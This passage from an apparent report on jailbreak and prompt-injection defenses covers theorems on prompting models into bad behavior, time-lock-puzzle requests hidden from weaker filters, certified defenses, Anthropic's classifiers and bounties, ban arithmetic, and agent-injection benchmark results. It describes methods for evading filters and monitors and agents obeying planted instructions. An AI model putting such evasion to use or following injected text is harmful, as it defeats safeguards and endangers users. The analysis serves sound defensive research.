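[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt full of sentences that only the bad generator would be likely to write makes the second factor large. Wolf and colleagues assume that, however long the text already is, each further sentence written by the bad generator raises the logarithm of that factor by more than some fixed amount β on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a prompt of about

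(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences is enough to bring the model's behavior within ε of the bad generator's, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

Suppose that β is 2 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives about 9 sentences if α is one in a million, and about 12 if better training cuts α to one in a billion. The bad behavior is then 1,000 times rarer without a prompt, but the attacker needs only three or four more sentences to elicit it.

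Some other precautions help in a similarly limited way. If the developer starts every conversation with a text that encourages good behavior, the prompt an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the software generates n answers and returns the best behaved one, the attacker needs about ln(n)/β extra sentences, which is between three and four when n is 1,000 and β is 2.

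Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy to make disagreeable statements, then used a series of its statements as a prompt for the original model. The original began to behave like the copy after a few sentences. This was close to their estimate of three, which they based on how quickly the two models' predictions converged. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

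The proof relies heavily on the assumption about β. A model might give a harmful answer with a probability of one in a trillion whatever text comes before it. Although that probability is above zero, no prompt could raise it. The theorem does not apply to such a model, because one harmful sentence would not make the next more likely. The outputs of real models do depend on the tone and character of the preceding text, so the assumption is plausible for many behaviors. But Wolf and colleagues measured β only with stand-ins for the two generators, on behaviors such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Those measurements do not show how a current model would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

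The proof also allows prompts of any length, while a real model accepts only a limited amount of text. If β were 0.01 and the model could accept 1,000 sentences, the theorem would guarantee that the odds grow by a factor of only about e^10, or 22,000. If α were one in a billion, that growth would be too small to guarantee the attacker a prompt that fits. The same 1,000 sentences would be far more than enough if β were 2.

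The theorem also doesn't show how much work an attack takes. An attacker cannot sample sentences from the bad part of someone else's model, so Wolf and colleagues had to train a substitute. The prompt lengths in the theorem are upper limits, and a clever attacker may find a shorter prompt, but finding it could take a great deal of work. Finally, the theorem covers a fixed model that answers every prompt. A developer can put a filter in front of the model, and the filter may well detect a page of vicious text.

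Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. They tested two behaviors on one old model, which is not enough to establish this.

### Requests that a weaker filter cannot read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that decides which prompts reach the model can work if it must be much faster than the model and let nearly all innocent prompts through. The proof assumes that a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle exists. The filter has to be much faster because otherwise the developer might as well use the filter's intelligence in place of the model's.

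A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for the result of squaring a number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker builds n by multiplying two secret prime numbers, p and q, and can use them as a shortcut. For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker instead calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and finds 2^4 = 16 immediately. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how a solver without them could finish much faster than by repeated squaring, even with many computers working in parallel.

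Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker gives these bits to a small, harmless text generator and gets an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot tell this prompt from any other that the generator might have written.

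The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, since an ordinary chatbot does not normally search harmless prompts for hidden puzzles. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum that stole more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter would fail.

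A simpler version of the problem arises when a capable model can read a cipher or rare language that a small filter cannot. A user can then get past the filter by writing in it. The developer can use a stronger filter, or one that reads the main model's internal activity, which the theorem does not rule out. Either option loses some of the speed or independence that made a separate filter attractive.

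A filter can also check the model's answers, since a disguised request may lead to an undisguised recipe. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about such output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But the theorem needs a type of harm that the filter cannot recognize efficiently, and they construct one by hiding the harm in another puzzle. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A refund limit is one such case, since the code only compares two amounts.

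Their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe therefore goes further than the theorems. The theorems do show that nobody can guarantee that a filter weaker than the model will catch every harmful request, at least without knowing more about the model or the harm.

### Certificates for small changes

Some defenses come with a proof. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in every copy, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. The method targets attacks that add a strange string of characters to a request, because such strings often stop working after a few changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the guarantee. If q is the chance that a changed copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defense succeeds on M copies with probability

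Σ C(M, t) · q^t · (1 − q)^(M − t), summed from t = M/2 (rounded up) to M

where C(M, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of M. With 10 copies and q at 80%, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. With q at 40%, it succeeds only 37% of the time.

The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks fell gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore offers a weaker guarantee that allows a small chance of success even after k changes. Attacks that persuade the model in plain English are even harder to stop by changing characters, since the model can still follow an argument that has a few typos. The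 best-of-N experiments showed that models can understand even heavily scrambled requests.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete parts of the prompt instead. A simplified example shows how this can lead to a proof. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, and the software repeatedly keeps 10 of them at random, asks the model about each sample and takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes 3 words, about 73% of the samples contain none of the changed words, so the attacker can affect at most 27% of the votes. If more than 77% of the votes on the original prompt were for refusal, changing any 3 words cannot overturn the majority. If the attacker changes 20 words, about 90% of the samples contain at least one of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

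Cheng and colleagues also trained their model to handle prompts with missing pieces. On Llama 3, they cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, while methods that alter characters kept 74.3%.

This is worst-case safety in the strict sense, but only for prompts that differ from a given starting prompt in a limited number of places. That limit suits image recognition, where an attacker wants the altered picture to still look like a stop sign. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular starting prompt, so the text that works may be very different from any prompt the certificate covers.

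A proof can cover more when it concerns what a system is allowed to do rather than what the model says. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combined a measured defense, which stopped 94% of fixed injections, with a proved limit on which text could authorize an action. Adaptive attackers did somewhat better than the fixed injections against the measured defense, but all 12 of their attempts to get an unauthorized action failed. Twelve attempts would be weak evidence on their own, but here they only check a proof that also covers the attacks nobody tried.

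### Cryptography also relies on probability

Even encryption can fail, because an attacker might guess the key, so it may seem unfair to criticize trained behavior for leaving a small chance of failure.

An attacker is far less likely to guess a cryptographic key than to make a model fail, even if the model rarely fails. A common type of key has 128 bits, which allows 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who made a trillion guesses a second for 10 billion years would have about one chance in a billion of finding the key. A model that fails once in a million attempts would probably fail within days against an attacker making ten attempts a second.

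The claims also cover different attackers. As Nasr and colleagues explain, cryptographers define security against all possible attackers within a stated limit on computing power. Cryptographers then argue that each of these attackers, including any who use methods nobody has thought of, has only a negligible chance of success. "Negligible" means that as the key gets longer, the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The success rates for language models describe only the attacks that someone ran. MetaSecAlign's 2% was accurate for one set of attacks, but a different method reached 96%.

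A cryptographer can also double the work of guessing a key by adding one bit, which takes the defender almost no extra effort. Redwood's adversarial training took several months of work to double the time a contractor needed to find a failure, the equivalent of one extra bit.

Cryptographic guarantees also depend on assumptions, mainly that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Ball and colleagues point out that quantum algorithms could break the repeated-squaring puzzle. Programmers also make mistakes when implementing sound methods. But the assumptions are explicit, and many people have spent decades trying to refute them. Nobody has yet stated a comparable assumption about language models that would imply that no prompt within an attacker's means can produce a given harm.

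A developer can still use cryptography to limit what a model can do. If a bank accepts a payment only with the customer's digital signature, and the agent has no access to the signing key, no prompt can make the agent forge the signature. But an agent under an attacker's influence could persuade the customer to sign a payment they shouldn't make.

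## Classifiers that guard against help with weapons

Anthropic relies on classifiers to stop conversations they classify as dangerous, because no rule as simple as a signature check can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Skilled people are looking for the classifiers' mistakes, and a mistake could, at worst, lead to a weapon that kills many people.

### From written rules to a filter

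In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of plain-English rules that describe harmful and harmless categories of text. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless categories, the classifier would block far more innocent questions.

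A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and a model also invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

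The original system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Because the output is checked as it is written, users can start reading at once, and the output classifier can still stop a harmful answer if the input classifier misses the request.

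### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from an unguarded model. Nobody got acceptable answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six.

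They estimated from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible with one every 1,600 hours or so. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

This version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later one, trained on rules about chemical weapons, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. The later version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, about one in 260, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

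### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the original design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of them worked on all eight, and each of those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

The main weakness was that the output classifier checked the answer without the request, and some answers look harmful only when read alongside the request. The researchers therefore used one classifier to check both together, which increased compute by half. To reduce this, they added an earlier check that needs much less compute.

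In the final version, that cheap check is a probe. The main model computes thousands of internal numbers for every token it processes, and the probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. It averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not set it off. If the average is high, a separate classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

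final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Combining the probe with the separate classifier works well because their mistakes are less similar than those of two separate classifiers. Butler and Finelli's warning about programs that fail together still applies, but less strongly.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

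| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly costs less to run, but its gain in security is less certain because the tests found so few jailbreaks. If it were as easy to break as the original, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one jailbreak about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the version in the third row, that would happen about half the time.

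Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty found a method that worked on all eight questions against the version in the third row either, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty can fail to turn up methods that the best attackers would find.

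Jailbreaking also tends to make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 49% and 32% under two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined. Someone without training in chemistry might not notice that a jailbroken model had given them a wrong procedure. But the difference between the two scores under attack suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

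### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers of the same general design. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. A small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

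After a false alarm, the user now usually gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. Anthropic could therefore make the classifiers very cautious, and at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. According to Anthropic, the classifiers still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The arrangement works only if the weaker model can do much less harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that in a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus also has its own classifiers for biological and chemical weapons.

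The attack tests that Anthropic describes in most detail concern hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons. The launch announcement mentions a bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, nearly all of that effort, about 100,000 attempts, targeted Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, so the result is weaker evidence about Fable than it sounds. Two of those attacks succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. Fable received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as many real attackers could.

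The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer task, but they could not reliably get long tasks completed before the release. The institute cautioned against using these times to rank Fable against other models, because it was adapting its methods to a new setting. The times do show that hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing.

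Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. In its own test, an automated attacker that could go back after a block completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks using Fable 5, compared with 57% using Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been jailbroken and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from Fable and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also said that the method had worn down the model's refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers, and that a review of recent usage had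 found no successful bypass leading to dangerous content.

Outsiders cannot check that review. But refusals and classifiers are separate defenses, and getting past one does not disable the other. Anthropic does not rely on trained refusals alone to prevent help with weapons, and it called the weakness of conversational refusals a well-known limitation of nearly all language models.

Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

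Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It considers the finding a minor jailbreak into a "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

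A classifier that lets through even 1% of attempts would not stop someone who can keep trying. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the dispute is as much about how useful a successful attempt is as about how often attempts succeed.

Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that let an attacker find the Log4Shell vulnerability before anyone knew of it would have been serious in 2021. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects that flaw.

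Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model or for Fable 5. Critical is the highest level, so this does not rule out a jailbreak one level lower. The outside tests were fairly reassuring. The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, its testers produced a working attack on a publicly known vulnerability, but only with a second, weaker model supplying essential steps. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 questions, both of a kind that also has legitimate uses.

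Fable 5.2 followed in November and kept the same division. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public model has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations that want Mythos have to apply.

### Making success slow, costly and noticeable

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Detection makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed, because attackers who get caught cannot simply keep trying.

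Suppose an attempt succeeds with chance p, and a failed attempt leads to a ban with chance d. Let P be the chance that an attacker with one account succeeds before a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes a ban and is back at the start:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) · P

Solving for P gives

P = p / [p + (1 − p)d]

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. If p is 0.1% and d is 5%, P is about 2%. But an attacker who opens 50 new accounts, one after another, has a 1 − (1 − P)^50 chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%.

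| Success per attempt (p) | Ban per failure (d) | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

When p is much smaller than d, P is close to p/d, so banning attackers ten times as often helps about as much as making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed.

At a 5% ban rate, an account lasts about 20 attempts on average. Fifty accounts therefore supply about 1,000 attempts, which give the attacker the same 63% chance of at least one success as 1,000 attempts without bans. Bans force the attacker to get a new account about every 20 attempts but don't make any single attempt harder, so their value depends on how hard it is to get accounts. If an account needs only a new email address, creating 50 may take an afternoon. If each needs a verified identity, the attacker has to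 find 50 people or forge 50 sets of documents. The June suspension showed that Anthropic could not yet check even nationality quickly.

A company can lower an attacker's chance of success by looking for patterns across accounts. In the illustration, that chance falls from 63% to 18% if the company recognizes the pattern and blocks the method after the tenth account. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

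The company cannot raise d as far as it likes, because doing so would also get innocent people banned. Suppose classifiers flag 0.05% of ordinary requests and the company bans everyone at the first flag. If the flags were spread evenly across users, a harmless user would have a 39% chance of being banned within 1,000 requests. In practice, most flags would fall on biologists and security engineers, who have good reasons to ask about these subjects. The company therefore has to wait for a suspicious pattern before banning someone, which gives attackers more attempts.

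Developers have to patch jailbreaks quickly because they can spread. Finding a universal jailbreak may take weeks, but anyone who learns of it afterward may succeed on nearly every try. Banning users after failed attempts then does little, because few attempts fail. Anthropic has set up a program for researchers to report jailbreaks and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures help with jailbreaks that someone reports or posts. If an attacker keeps one secret, the company has to find it in its own traffic.

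The protection needed also depends on what an attacker gains from one success. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to many different questions to build a weapon. In the illustration, an attacker who needed ten separate answers and had no universal jailbreak would use up about 500 accounts on average. An expert who lacks only one fact, or a hacker who needs only one working attack on an important system, would need far fewer. For these attackers, a 2% chance of success per account may be far too high.

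By this argument, the classifiers are a reasonable safeguard for a model that can help with weapons, provided the company notices and responds to attacks in time. Anthropic judges that even with all its protections, Mythos 5 poses a low but "still not negligible" risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Why this cannot protect a model with public weights

All these measures require the company to run the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the classifiers. The developer has no accounts to ban and no traffic to monitor, so in the formula d is zero and P is 1 for any p above zero. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

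Trained refusals come with a model's weights, but users can retrain the model to remove them. Users can also leave out any safeguard added around the model. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has to make sure beforehand that the model cannot give dangerous help.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

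Publicly released model weights also limit how long classifiers on other models remain useful. Once attackers can download a model that gives equally good help with a weapon, they have no reason to spend weeks getting past the classifiers on another.

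## Prompt injection against coding and browser agents

Banning accounts does little against prompt injection, because the account that encounters the planted instructions belongs to the victim. Coding agents read files that strangers wrote and can run commands on the user's computer. Browser agents can be attacked through any page they visit. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user, since an attacker can then make it send the data out.

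VentureBeat noted in February 2026 that Anthropic had begun to break down its prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and added safeguards. This makes the company's Claude models a good case for examining whether training has made such attacks manageable.

### The newest detailed results

The most complete recent figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people plant instructions meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files or spend money. Its benchmark uses 1,804 of these attacks that tended to work on more than one model, and runs them against newer models in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

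| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The single-attempt figure for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for attacks of this kind is probably still very low, between about 0.02% and 0.16%.

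The same model did much worse against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic reports that when Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the scenarios. In the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios. However, Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they attacked twelve published defenses.

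Anthropic also runs probes that inspect files, web pages and other tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model only as more resistant than Opus 5. The cheap model Haiku 5.5, released in October, also improved a great deal, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Progress in cheap models matters because companies use them for large volumes of repetitive work, which gives attackers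 more chances.

### How the figures changed in a year

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Even so, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Success rates against competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

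By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, on a newer benchmark. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol therefore succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. OpenAI has since replaced Sol with the GPT-6 models, which these figures do not cover.

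The 63% and 2.0% rates are not directly comparable, because the first allows 100 attempts, the second allows only 15, and the benchmarks contain different attacks. The drop therefore doesn't show that Claude became 30 times safer. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published one chart for planted instructions alone and another that added jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user, which raised the success rates. The figures that journalists quoted may include attacks that are not prompt injections in the sense used here.

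Measured attack success rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Comparing two models on the same test is more reliable, and by that measure Opus 5 did improve on Opus 4.8.

The benchmark also favors new models. Anthropic explains that models do worse if they were targets in the contests that supplied the attacks, because contestants tailor attacks to the model they are attacking. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of the comparison. This is fair to the models, but a new model is then tested only on attacks that people wrote for other models. It may look less resistant once people start attacking it directly.

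Results against Shade have not improved steadily. The next table covers coding agents without the probes, in extended thinking mode, where the model reasons before it acts.

| Model and date of report | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 67.5% |
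| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 77.5% |

Part of the rise after February probably came from a stronger attacker, since Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models. But this doesn't easily explain why Opus 5 did so much worse in September than in July. Sonnet 5 had the same result in both reports (7 of 40 scenarios), which suggests that the attack had not become much stronger between them.

A likelier cause is a change in the software around the model. In September, Anthropic ran these tests for the first time with the misuse classifiers that can pass a request to Opus 4.8. In July, Shade had succeeded against that older model in 7% of attempts with extended thinking and 17% without. If this explanation is right, a safeguard against malicious users made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Anthropic found that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at almost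 the same rate whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 answered.

### Attempts and scenarios

The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios broken at least once, which is the same as ASR@N.

In the July coding test, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 with extended thinking, or about 45 out of 8,000. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of breaking any one of them within 200 attempts would have been

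1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 67%

and Shade should have broken about 27 of the 40. It actually broke 13. Within those 13, attempts succeeded about 1.7% of the time, three times the overall rate. The weakness was concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as it was with harmful requests in the best-of-N experiments.

Anthropic published similar results for agents that operate a computer through its screen and agents that browse the web. The last column shows how many scenarios the attacker would have broken if every scenario had been equally vulnerable.

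| Opus 5 with extended thinking, no added safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Successes were most concentrated in the computer use test, where all of the roughly 15 came in a single scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, which gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. All 2,600 of Shade's attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. In the browser test, more than 40% of attempts succeeded in the 11 scenarios where any did.

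The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any of the 14 computer-use scenarios. A company faces a serious problem if its agent does tasks like those in the vulnerable scenario, but may face almost none if the tasks are more like the others. Attackers who can find out which tasks are vulnerable will target those and succeed much more often than the average suggests.

When successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios, the developer's job is somewhat easier, because a few weak scenarios are easier to study and fix than a small weakness everywhere. But a scenario in which every attack failed is not necessarily safe. By the rule of three, 200 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

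Concentration also explains the curve for Opus 4.5. If every attempt had an equal and independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once within 100 attempts in 99% of cases. The actual rate was 63%, so all 100 attempts failed against more than a third of the targets.

### No successes in 1,290 attempts

In the July results for browser agents, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 when no safeguards were added. Anthropic's auto mode adds the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

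A program inside each test environment checked whether the injection had worked. This is an improvement on the browser test for Opus 4.5, in which another language model judged the outcome and sometimes raised false alarms. Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the planted text, so the zero does not come from agents missing the attack.

None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, but they were probably not independent, because successes cluster heavily by scenario. Ten attempts at one scenario therefore tell us much less than one attempt at each of ten. A more cautious estimate counts scenarios. By the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a success are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable. If the attempts were independent, the same rule would put the success rate per attempt below about 0.23%. Opus 5 also had no successes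 against it with extended thinking off, but that run adds little evidence because it used the same scenarios.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an earlier success rate of zero did not last. In November 2025, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in computer use, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic responded that it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, according to VentureBeat, the success rate against the next model, Opus 4.6, was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Either a weaker model or a stronger attack could explain the increase from zero.

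The browser result is weaker evidence about training than The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, suggested. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With it on, only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded, and the difference between one success and none could easily be chance. The success rate against Mythos 5 fell from 29.7% without safeguards to zero with them.

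Training made Opus 5 about eight times harder to attack than Opus 4.8. Auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 400. The added layers, which are themselves trained models, provided most of the protection.

### Do the layers fail independently?

Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier "fail independently" because the probes check what comes into the model and the classifier checks the actions that go out. An attack has to get past both. That much is true by design, but their failures may still coincide, as they did in the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed. The chance that both miss an attack is

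P(both miss) = P(probes miss) · P(classifier misses, given that the probes missed)

Suppose the probes and the classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the classifier instead misses half of the attacks that get past the probes, 2.5% get past both.

The probes and the classifier will probably miss some of the same attacks. The probes may not flag a planted note that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the classifier may not flag the resulting action, such as sharing a file with that colleague, because it looks ordinary too. An attacker who adapts would look for this kind of text. Still, the design is sensible, because checking two different things should leave fewer shared misses than checking the same text twice.

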